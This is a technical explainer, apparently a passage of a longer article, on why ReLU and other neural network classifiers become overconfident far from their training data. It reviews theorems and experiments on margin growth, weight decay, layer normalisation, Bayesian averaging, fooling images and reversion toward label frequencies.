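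### How much is proved for deep networks

Soudry and colleagues' theorem extends to deep networks only in restricted cases. One case is training a single layer of a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. That layer's weights converge to a maximum-margin direction if the training loss goes to zero and, from some point on, no unit switches between zero and positive output on any training example. This case doesn't cover ordinary training, which changes all the layers together.

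More general proofs exist for *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor α multiplies every output by α^L for some fixed L. A three-layer ReLU network with no constant terms is homogeneous with L = 3, so doubling its weights multiplies its logits by eight. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes results by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky for such networks, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is small enough, it continues to zero and the weights converge in direction. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but it may not maximize the margin even locally.

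This extends the conclusion about unseen inputs. The loss can approach zero only if the weights grow without limit. By homogeneity, the logit at any input is the network's output with the weights scaled to length 1, multiplied by their actual length to the power L. So the logit diverges at every input where the limiting network's output isn't zero. In a ReLU network, that output can be zero throughout a region where no unit is active.

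Many practical networks aren't homogeneous, including residual networks (ResNets), which have connections that skip layers. In 2022, Vardi described the behaviour of non-homogeneous networks as poorly understood. The gradient argument still applies to them, since scaling up the last layer lowers the loss whenever all the training examples are classified correctly. The theorems for homogeneous networks also establish a limiting direction.

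### Weight decay, early stopping and single-pass training

Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. For a single example with x = 1, weight w and penalty λw²/2, the total loss is lowest where the penalty's gradient, λw, equals the magnitude of the example's gradient, 1/(1 + exp(w)).

| Penalty λ | Best margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.966 |
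| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.0001 | 7.2 | 0.9993 |

A penalty on the weight makes the margin finite, but cutting the penalty tenfold adds only about 2 to the margin, so confidence is high over a wide range of penalties. Because the penalty applies to the weight and not to the confidence, a larger input allows a larger margin. With an input of 10 instead of 1, the margin reaches 7.2 with a penalty of 0.01.

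Guo and colleagues varied weight decay in a 110-layer ResNet and found that calibration kept improving as they increased it, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Anyone who tunes weight decay for accuracy will therefore choose too little for the best calibration. Guo and colleagues also noted that the best ImageNet models of 2015 used a tenth as much weight decay as those of earlier years.

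Early stopping involves a similar trade-off. In the CIFAR-10 run, the lowest validation loss in the table is at epoch 50, when the error was 12.4%, so stopping there would have given up the later improvement to 8.9%. Soudry and colleagues recommend using validation error instead of validation loss to decide when to stop. This helps accuracy but lets the logits keep growing. Kallel and colleagues selected their networks by validation accuracy, and their standard cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-10 had a calibration error of 0.059 at a test accuracy of 92.6%.

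In single-pass training, which Soudry and colleagues mention as an extreme form of early stopping, the network trains on each example only once. Every step uses new examples, so training can't keep raising the network's confidence on those it has already fitted. The network gets some of the new examples wrong, and confident errors add heavily to the loss, which limits the growth of the logits just as the flipped labels did. If the network is wrong on 5% of new examples and its logits are equally far apart on all of them, the gap that minimizes the loss is ln 19, or about 2.9. At an error rate of 1% it is about 4.6, so the best level of confidence still rises as the network becomes more accurate.

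Designers can also change the loss, for example by using LogitNorm, which fixes the length of the logit vector during training, or label smoothing, which lowers the target probability from 1 to about 0.9. With weight decay, early stopping or single-pass training, confident errors on inputs unlike the training data, such as shoes, still add nothing to the loss, so those errors don't limit how large the logits grow.

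### Two measurements from 2026

In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured the confidence of three image classifiers while studying how to stop people from copying a classifier through its outputs. The margin here is the top logit minus the second-highest, whether or not the top class is correct.

| Data set | Classes | Accuracy | Median confidence | Margin: 10th percentile, median, 90th percentile |
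|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.7% | above 0.99999 | 3.9, 14.4, 21.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 80.1% | 0.9996 | 1.1, 8.3, 17.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 71.2% | 0.994 | 0.7, 5.5, 15.0 |

The CIFAR networks were trained for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0001. This standard amount of decay did not prevent margins above 14 on half of the CIFAR-10 images. Margins vary widely within each data set. On CIFAR-100, 13.4% of images have a margin below 1.

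These figures describe ordinary evaluation images, not unfamiliar ones. A high median confidence doesn't prove overconfidence either, since a network that is right 92.7% of the time could have nearly 100% confidence on the easier half of the images and classify nearly all of them correctly. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that model quality, not the number of classes, determines overconfidence, but three networks that differ in architecture, data and pretraining can't establish that. These networks also can't isolate the effect of cross-entropy, presumably the training loss here, without a comparison to another loss.

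*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (Cacioli, 2026) compares small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and with squared error, which penalises the squared distance between the outputs and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The experiment used ten random seeds and 25 epochs for each loss. The networks used predictive coding, an unusual design in which layers adjust their activity to reduce the errors in their predictions of one another.

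| Training loss | Accuracy | Logit norm | Average margin | AUROC, right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.5% | 11.52 | 2.69 | 0.842 |
| Squared error | 79.0% | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.836 |

Cross-entropy made the logit vectors about 15 times as long, with almost no difference in accuracy or in how well the outputs ranked right answers above wrong ones (AUROC). The ranking used the gap between the two largest softmax probabilities on 1,280 familiar test images. A similar AUROC on this task doesn't imply a similar AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

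Much of the difference in length follows from the targets. The target vector for squared error has a length of 1, so a reasonable fit would produce a norm of about 0.78. Softmax isn't a sensible way to read confidence from these outputs, because even a perfect fit, with one output at 1 and nine at 0, gives a confidence of only 0.23. The experiment also compares losses after a fixed amount of training and doesn't track growth over time. After 25 epochs, the average margin under cross-entropy was 2.69, far below the median of 14.4 in Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 network. Longer training may be one reason, but the two networks differ in many other ways.

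Cacioli then divided the cross-entropy networks' logits by about 15 to match the smaller norm. The AUROC fell from 0.841 to 0.789, so in these networks the larger scale had helped to rank right answers above wrong ones, even though it raised confidence in both. Rescaling can change the AUROC because, with more than two classes, it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Logits of 4, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.965, and logits of 3, 0 and −8 give 0.953. Dividing all of them by 4 reverses the order, to 0.576 and 0.651. Rescaling can also reorder inputs ranked by the gap between their top two probabilities.

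## Why can confidence approach certainty far from the data?

Longer training raises confidence by enlarging the weights. Even with fixed weights, confidence can rise as the input moves away from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network, confidence tends to 1 as the input moves farther out in almost any direction. Their proof uses the network's architecture and assumes nothing about the loss.

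### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

Take a two-class network with a single input x and two hidden ReLU units, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2.5). The logit of class B is always 0, and the logit of class A is

0.5 × max(0, x − 1) − 0.2 × max(0, x − 2.5)

The network's logit follows a different straight line in each of three regions. When x is below 1, both units are off and the logit is 0. Between 1 and 2.5, only one unit is on and the logit rises with a slope of 0.5. Above 2.5, both units are on, the slope drops to 0.3, and the logit equals 0.3x.

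A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region the pattern of units that are on and off is fixed. Each layer then multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant, and several such steps in a row are equivalent to a single one. The logits within a region are therefore an affine function of the input x, written Vx + a. The matrix V has one row per class, and the row v_k gives the rate at which the logit of class k changes with each input coordinate.

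N units have at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region has flat boundaries and is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Convolutions, residual connections, average pooling and max pooling keep the network piecewise affine.

### Following a ray outward

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor t moves it along a ray from the origin. If no region's matrix V has two identical rows, then for almost every x the confidence at tx tends to 1 as t grows.

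1. The ray ends in one region. It can't leave a convex region and return, because the segment between the two visits would lie inside that region. With finitely many regions, it crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays where it is.
2. In that last region, the logit of class k is t(v_k·x) + a_k, a straight line in t with slope v_k·x.
3. Let m be the class with the steepest slope. Its lead over class k is t(v_m − v_k)·x + (a_m − a_k). The first term grows without limit and the second is constant, so the lead goes to infinity.
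4. The confidence is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−lead over class k)), summed over the other classes. Every exponential goes to zero, so the confidence goes to 1.

Two slopes are equal only if (v_m − v_k)·x = 0. If the rows v_m and v_k differ, the solutions form a flat slice of the input space with zero volume, so the two slopes differ for almost every x.

If the rows are identical, the lead is constant and confidence can settle below 1. In the small network, both rows are zero when x is below 1, so confidence stays at 0.5 however far left the input moves. Hein and colleagues find identical rows hard to imagine in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant anyway. If some regions do have identical rows, the theorem fails only in those regions.

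To the right of 2.5, the same network behaves as the theorem predicts:

| x | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.9975 |
| 40 | 12 | 0.999994 |

Training determines the slopes, and therefore how far out the confidence becomes extreme. If further training doubles the last layer's weights, the slope becomes 0.6 and the confidence reaches 0.9975 at 10 instead of 20.

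Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all the logits by a constant. This can slow the rise in confidence but doesn't prevent high confidence far from the data. A temperature of 10 cuts the slope from 0.3 to 0.03, so confidence reaches 0.9975 at x = 200 instead of x = 20. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because these answers have high confidence.

### A network whose confidence returns to 1/K

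Hein and colleagues contrast this with a radial basis function (RBF) network, an older design that places a bump around each training example. The logit of class k is

f_k(x) = Σ_l c_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where x_l is a training example, c_kl is a learned weight and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero. All the logits are then nearly equal, and softmax gives each class about 1/K.

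The theorem states how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest such total. The gap between any two logits is then at most A exp(−γr²). Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this distance is 2.6. If training enlarges the weights until A is a million, the distance grows only to 4.0. The same weight growth would make a ReLU network's logits ten thousand times steeper, but it barely extends the area where the RBF network is confident.

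Both theorems cover networks trained with cross-entropy, so the loss alone does not force high confidence far from the training data. However, the RBF network's low confidence there depends only on distance from the training examples, so a 7 written in an unusual style also gets low confidence if its image is far from all of them.

### How far is far?

Hein and colleagues tested the ReLU theorem on networks trained normally, with weight decay, on four image collections. For each of 10,000 random noise images, they searched for the smallest factor, 1 or more, by which they had to multiply the image for the network to reach 99.9% confidence.

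| Training data | Median factor | Clipped images above 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The digit network needed very little scaling. Even networks trained to be unconfident on noise reached 99.9% confidence once the scaling factor was large enough.

Far enough from the training data, networks are also more confident on noise than on real test images. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, multiplied noise images by 2,000 and used confidence to distinguish them from test images. The AUROC was 0.001 for a digit network and 0.109 for a CIFAR-10 network, where chance is 0.5. A confidence threshold would therefore reject the digits before the noise.

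Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels can therefore lie at most 28 units from the origin. The theorem needs unlimited distance, so it doesn't apply within this range. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which Hein and colleagues moved the scaled noise back into the valid range. If the noise is scaled by 8.1 and then clipped, about 88% of the pixel values end at full brightness. These images are valid but very odd, and plain networks were confident on nearly all of them. This result is evidence about mostly saturated noise and doesn't extend to photographs of shoes or classrooms.

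The theorem is more relevant to data without natural bounds, such as laboratory measurements. For example, if a patient's weight is entered in grams instead of kilograms, it is a thousand times too large, while the rest of the record is unchanged. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) study this case, in which a single feature grows, in *Know Your Limits*. They prove that, under conditions that include no zero entries in V, the network's output converges to a fixed prediction. Several common measures of uncertainty then converge to fixed levels too.

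### Normalisation and transformers

Some networks rescale their inputs or activations, and whether the proof still works depends on how they do it. If a program first scales every input to length 1, x and 40x become the same input, so confidence is constant along the ray. The more common method, subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation, leaves the network piecewise affine, so the theorem still applies.

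For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the activations by 40 leaves the result unchanged, and for a layer of n units the normalised vector has length √n before any learned rescaling. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that this bounds everything computed from the normalised layer, including the logits. Batch normalisation gives no such bound on unfamiliar inputs, because after training it uses fixed statistics from the training data.

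Bounded logits can still allow very high confidence. With 100 units, the normalised vector has length 10. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by up to 10, which gives a confidence of 0.99995. Training that enlarges the last layer's weights also raises the maximum confidence.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a bound that takes training into account. They analyse infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, and average the output over random starting weights. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make this average output grow without limit. Including one layer normalisation layer anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the average output bounded for every training set and every input.

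This guarantee depends on how the network is trained. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that, even with layer normalisation, there may be no single bound that holds for every weight setting that minimises the training loss. Gradient descent from a random start avoids the extreme settings, at least in infinitely wide networks.

Their experiments with ordinary networks agree with the theory. When fitted to curves with one input, networks without layer normalisation extended the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while those with it levelled off. In a test on proteins larger than any in the training set, layer normalisation raised the share of variance explained from 0.31 to 0.50. But levelling off is wrong when the trend continues beyond the data, as it may.

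Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, usually contain many layer normalisations or close variants. They also contain attention, which isn't piecewise affine, so the ReLU theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Ziomek and colleagues extend their bound to a broad family of architectures that can include attention, provided that the network begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. Their result is for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, and it doesn't give a figure for softmax confidence. There seems to be no equivalent theorem for transformers trained with cross-entropy. A language model's input is also a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, so it can't be scaled up like a numerical input.

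*Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) attributes overconfidence in transformers to outputs growing during training. It proposes limiting how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. That should help over short distances, but a limit on the slope alone can't keep confidence low at unlimited distances. The small ReLU network has a slope of only 0.3 far from the data, and its confidence still tends to 1.

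### An extra class that grows faster

Rashid and colleagues change the architecture by adding a class for unfamiliar inputs. Let G(x) be the vector of activations in the last hidden layer. The ordinary logits are linear in G(x), and the logit of the extra class is

w·G(x)² + b

where the square applies to each activation separately and every weight in w is positive. Far out in a ReLU network, G(x) normally grows in proportion to distance. The ordinary logits then grow at most in proportion to distance, while the extra one grows with its square.

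Suppose that the two ordinary logits are 0.3t and 0, as in the small network, and that the extra logit is 0.01t² − 5.

| Distance t | Larger ordinary logit | Extra logit | Probability of that ordinary class | Probability of the extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | −4 | 0.952 | 0.0009 |
| 20 | 6 | −1 | 0.997 | 0.0009 |
| 40 | 12 | 11 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 60 | 18 | 31 | 0.000002 | 0.999998 |

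Rashid and colleagues prove that, with this extra class, a network's confidence in an ordinary class cannot tend to 1, whatever its architecture. They also prove that in ReLU networks, under a condition like the one on identical rows, the extra class eventually becomes the most probable along almost every ray. This guarantee concerns only the limit, so an ordinary class can become more probable before it becomes less so.

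An extra class with an ordinary linear logit has no such guarantee, because any of the classes may have the steepest slope. The researchers compared the two designs on noise multiplied by 10,000, averaging over five training runs. The table gives the FPR95, the share of noise that each network accepted as familiar.

| Training data | No extra class | Linear extra class | Squared extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
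| MNIST | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 53.5% | 0% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 80% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 20% | 0% |

The averages of 20% and 80% have error bars of 20 points. Five runs would give exactly these averages and error bars if one run or four runs, respectively, failed completely and the rest made no errors. Success on one kind of distant input also didn't guarantee success on another. When the researchers moved noise a long way in a random direction instead of scaling it, the linear extra class on MNIST accepted 99.9% of it, while the squared version again accepted none.

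Both designs learned the extra class from 300,000 unrelated images. The guarantee follows from the square and the positive weights, so it doesn't depend on those images, but performance on realistic unfamiliar images probably does. On a mixture of other image collections and noise, CIFAR-10 networks had an average FPR95 of 51.1% without an extra class, 5.7% with the linear one and 6.0% with the squared one. The square made no visible difference at these shorter distances.

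*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a separate network that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Restricting the sign of that network's output weights guarantees that the combined confidence falls with distance from the training data.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

Bayesian methods use a probability distribution over weights instead of a single trained set, and average the resulting predictions. Many weight settings fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions far from it, so averaging the predictions lowers confidence there.

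Kristiadi and colleagues analyse the two-class case with a Gaussian distribution. Let m be the logit gap at the mean weights and v the variance of that gap. A standard approximation gives

confidence ≈ sigmoid(|m| / √(1 + πv/8))

Far from the data in a ReLU network, m grows in proportion to distance and v in proportion to its square. The numerator and denominator therefore grow at the same rate, and the confidence approaches a constant below 1. The researchers prove an upper limit for this constant, and the limit is lower when the weights are more uncertain. The result holds even when only the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution.

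If the gap is 0.3t and its standard deviation is also 0.3t, the confidence approaches 0.831 as t grows. If the standard deviation is only 0.03t, the confidence approaches about 0.9999999. The limit is guaranteed to be below 1, but it can be very close to 1.

The Laplace approximation, the main method tested, works on an already trained network. It centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its spread from the curvature of the loss around them. Under the two-class approximation, the decision boundary stays in place, so accuracy doesn't change.

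In two-class experiments on noise multiplied by 100, this treatment of the last layer cut a CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the two-class minimum of 50%. For a network trained on two easily confused digits, mean confidence on the noise fell from 100% to 67.5%, but confidence on real test digits also fell, from 99.9% to 79.4%. The researchers had tuned the method partly on unscaled noise images, so the test noise wasn't an entirely new kind of input.

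The theorem doesn't cover more than two classes, and experiments with more classes gave mixed results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered a CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence to 17.4%, but left a network that classifies the ten digits at 99.9%, with an AUROC of only 0.096. The digit result doesn't fit Kristiadi and colleagues' statement that all their Bayesian methods performed well on distant inputs. Treating all the layers as uncertain did better on the digits, where the best version had a mean confidence of 55.6%.

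A later paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds a source of variance that grows with the cube of the distance, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU units with random weights. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, and the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K, again under approximations. The table continues the two-class example, with a standard deviation of 0.3t and an added variance of 0.01t³ in the last column.

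| Distance t | Single set of weights | Gaussian over weights | With cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.804 | 0.737 |
| 20 | 0.9975 | 0.824 | 0.707 |
| 40 | 0.999994 | 0.829 | 0.664 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.538 |

With the Gaussian alone, confidence hardly changes between 40 and 1,000. Ulmer and Cinà prove that confidence also levels off for ensembles (several networks whose predictions are averaged) and other approximate Bayesian methods, and they conclude that such methods can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. That conclusion seems too strong when confidence levels off well below its value on familiar inputs, as it did in most of the two-class experiments. But neither their theorem nor the Gaussian guarantee ensures that it will level off that low.

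The cubic variance removes this problem far from the training data, but its benefit varies closer to the data. In tests on five sets of unfamiliar images per network, with no outliers used for tuning, it cut the average FPR95 of a Bayesian digit network from 24.8% to 3.9%. For CIFAR-10, the average fell only from 29.8% to 29.6%.

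## How confident are trained classifiers on unfamiliar inputs in practice?

A ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as inputs move infinitely far from the training data, but valid images, such as a shoe shown to a digit classifier, are only a limited distance away. Measured confidence on valid images depends heavily on how researchers choose them. It gets close to 100% when they search for images that raise it. On images from an unrelated collection, it is usually lower than on familiar images but still far above 1/K, the confidence of a uniform guess among K classes.

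### Images evolved to fool a network

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for images that no person would recognise but a network would classify with high confidence. They used an evolutionary search, which changes images at random and keeps a new image if the network assigns it to some class with more confidence than it did any earlier image. One version of the search changes the pixels directly, and the other changes a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular patterns.

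| Network | What the search changes | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | Formula | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Formula | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit images looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet the pixel search mostly failed, though for 45 classes it found images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Regular patterns worked much better, and many contained a few features that distinguish the class. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. A few of these features can be enough for high confidence, because the network has only learned to tell its training classes apart.

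Many of the images also fooled other networks. On average, 64% of the images evolved for one ImageNet network got the same label from a second network with the same design but different starting weights, but only 6% got at least 99% confidence from both networks.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. On ImageNet, a new search for fooling images with regular patterns reached a median confidence of only 11.7%. On digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference, even though fooling images eventually made up a quarter of the training set.

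The experiments show that such images exist and that a simple search can find them. They don't measure how often classifiers are this confident on unfamiliar images, because the search keeps only the most successful of very many attempts.

### Images from other collections

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured confidence on images and text that nobody had optimised, and proposed it as a baseline score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These are some of their results:

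| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Mean confidence on unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.88 |
| MNIST | Typeface characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 0.95 |
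| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

The same percentage can mean different things in different rows. For the review classifier, which has two classes, 62% is fairly close to the minimum of 50%, while 56% is very high for a hundred classes. The newspaper network labels each word with its part of speech, and those labels still apply to weblogs, so some of its 93% confidence may be justified.

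The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 72% on the scenes and 80% on the familiar test images that it misclassified.

Hein and colleagues found a similar pattern in a CIFAR-10 network that they trained normally, with weight decay:

| Test images | Mean confidence | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.949 | – | – |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.850 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 71.5% |
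| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.872 | 66.7% |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.827 | 81.8% |
| Noise optimised to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.035 | 100% |

Average confidence was lower on every unfamiliar set except the optimised noise than on familiar inputs, but it was always at least 0.7, where the minimum possible is 0.1. The AUROC values were reasonably good, but the FPR95 was at least two thirds on every unfamiliar set.

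The researchers made the optimised noise by changing each pixel of a noise image by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raised confidence. After 200 steps, average confidence was 1.000 for all four of their networks, including those trained on digits, house numbers and CIFAR-100. The AUROC of 0.035 means that the network was almost always more confident on this noise than on a real photograph. So a network that is moderately confident on a random noise image can be almost certain about a nearby one.

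Their digit network had a mean confidence of 0.654 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that includes shoes, with an AUROC of 0.972. It was more confident on handwritten letters, at 0.821, and less confident on smoothed noise, at 0.463. The CIFAR-10 network, however, was more confident on smoothed noise than on photographs of new classes. How strange an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how confident a classifier will be.

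Confidence on noise has no typical value either. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network had a mean confidence of 91% on noise, about twice that of the network here, but the two experiments used different architectures and noise.

### Reversion to the label frequencies

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) find that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to approach the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. They argue that falling confidence is part of this more general pattern.

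For cross-entropy, the constant solution gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. Reverting to it therefore produces low confidence only if no class dominates that set. If ten digits are equally common in training, each gets a probability of 0.1, so approaching the solution lowers a classifier's confidence. But if 95% of the emails used to train a spam filter are legitimate, a filter that reverted fully would be 95% confident that any unfamiliar email is legitimate.

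The researchers tested networks on images and text, with several kinds of shift:

- CIFAR-10 photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions
- artistic renditions and sketches of ImageNet classes
- household objects in clip art and paintings, after training on product photographs
- new subtypes of the same animals and objects
- product reviews by new users

They used convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. Besides cross-entropy, they tested squared error and a regression loss for networks that predict both a value and a variance.

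To measure how far each test set had shifted from the training set, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart, using features from a separate pretrained network. For each test example, this classifier outputs a probability that the example came from the test set, and the out-of-distribution score is the average of these probabilities. The score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The researchers compared it with the average KL divergence between the tested network's predictions and the constant solution. Predictions moved closer to the constant solution as the score rose, and this trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and shifts.

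A prediction can move closer to the label frequencies and still be far from them. With ten equally common classes, the divergence between the two is ln 10 minus the entropy of the prediction. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine classes, the divergence is 1.99 at a confidence of 0.949 and 1.36 at 0.800, and it reaches zero only at 0.1. The confidence of Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on house numbers is therefore consistent with a trend towards the label frequencies, even though the network is still overconfident.

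The out-of-distribution score also has a weakness that Kang and colleagues acknowledge. A test set of only the training digits written with a thick pen would get a high score because it is readily distinguished from the full training set, but a network would classify it easily. For the product reviews, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident on their mistakes anyway, so this choice probably exaggerates the trend.

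All these tests keep the known classes and change only the style or subtype, as when a digit classifier is given a 7 written in chalk. They provide only indirect evidence about inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as a shoe.

### Activations that miss the weights

According to Kang and colleagues, this trend arises because training makes each layer's weights respond strongly to the directions in which familiar activations vary. Unfamiliar activations lie partly in other directions, so the product of weights and activations is smaller than for familiar inputs. The same thing happens in later layers, until the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds.

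Suppose the logit gap between two classes is the first of two activations plus a bias, which is zero. A familiar input with activations (4, 1) has a gap of 4 and a confidence of 0.982. An unfamiliar input with activations (1, 4) has an activation vector of the same length, but its gap is 1 and its confidence is 0.731. If the activations are (0, 4), the gap equals the bias and the confidence is 0.5. If three quarters of the training examples belonged to one class, a bias of ln 3 would give that class a probability of 0.75 on this last input, which matches the constant solution.

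Three measurements support this account. As the researchers rotated digits or added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, the products of weights and activations shrank in the later layers, and a smaller share of the activations' length lay along the main directions of the weight matrix. When they set the activations in a late layer to zero, the rest of the network produced outputs close to the constant solution. They found similar trends in a larger ImageNet network and in networks with batch or layer normalisation.

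With cross-entropy alone, we couldn't tell whether the networks were reverting to the label frequencies or their logits were simply shrinking, since equal logits also give equal probabilities. The regression networks help to separate the two explanations because their predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, as the constant solution requires, whereas shrinking would have lowered it.

### What the theorem assumes

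The theory covers a much narrower case than the experiments. It assumes two classes, a ReLU network without biases, an exponential loss, gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and inputs of length at most 1. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, training produces weight matrices that are close to rank one, so each layer responds mainly to a single direction. If unfamiliar inputs produce activations with only a small component along this direction at any layer, the theorem limits the average size of the final output.

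Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs miss the direction, and their measurements support this, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Their proof also assumes that training finds the weights with the smallest norm that give every training example the required margin. The general results for homogeneous networks guarantee only the first-order conditions for such a solution.

The stated bound is also loose. As the network gets deeper, the bound approaches a value of at least 1, the smallest training margin, even for activations with no component along the direction. An intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter expression that shrinks with depth, so the argument is stronger than the final formula.

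This theory is compatible with arbitrarily high confidence along rays because of its restriction on length. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. Suppose a familiar input of length 1 has a logit gap of 4 and an unfamiliar input of the same length has a gap of 0.1, giving confidences of 0.982 and 0.525. Multiplying the unfamiliar input by 100 raises its gap to 10 and its confidence to 0.99995. The gap grows more slowly with distance in an unfamiliar direction, but unless it is exactly zero, confidence still becomes high at a large enough distance.

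Valid images satisfy the length condition once their pixels are divided by a suitable constant, but that doesn't guarantee reversion. The clipped noise that Hein and colleagues tested is a counterexample.

Kang and colleagues report two more exceptions in their appendix. One is digits that they altered to mislead the classifier. The out-of-distribution score rose, but the predictions moved away from the label frequencies and the activations grew. They suggest that the alterations push activations towards the directions the weights use. The same may be true of fooling images and optimised noise, since searching for high confidence in effect means searching for those directions.

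The other exception, which involved no search, came from a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions reverted towards the constant solution when the researchers blurred the faces. When they added impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, the predictions moved further away and the estimated ages rose. The researchers guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They don't claim to know in advance which shifts will cause reversion.

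### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) already proposed a similar explanation for images of new classes in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. They argue that detection methods based on logits succeed mainly because these images lack familiar features, and that the network doesn't need to detect anything new.

Most of their experiments score inputs by the largest logit instead of confidence, but the argument also applies to confidence. The scan of a 7 had logits of 4, 1 and 0, and a confidence of 0.936. If an unfamiliar image activated the same features half as strongly, and the biases were zero, the logits would be 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence would be 0.736.

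In a network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features had an activation above 1 on an average image of a known class, compared with about six on images of the other four classes. To check that the missing features described objects and not backgrounds, the researchers trained another network on photographs with outlined objects, then blurred the objects and recorded which activations changed. On the new-class photograph with the smallest top logit, features that normally respond to the predicted class's objects and raise its logit contributed 6.2 less to that logit than on a typical known image. The other three types of feature contributed 1.3 less in total. Across all 857 photographs of new classes, the features that respond to the predicted class's objects and raise its logit accounted for nearly all the variation in the top logit.

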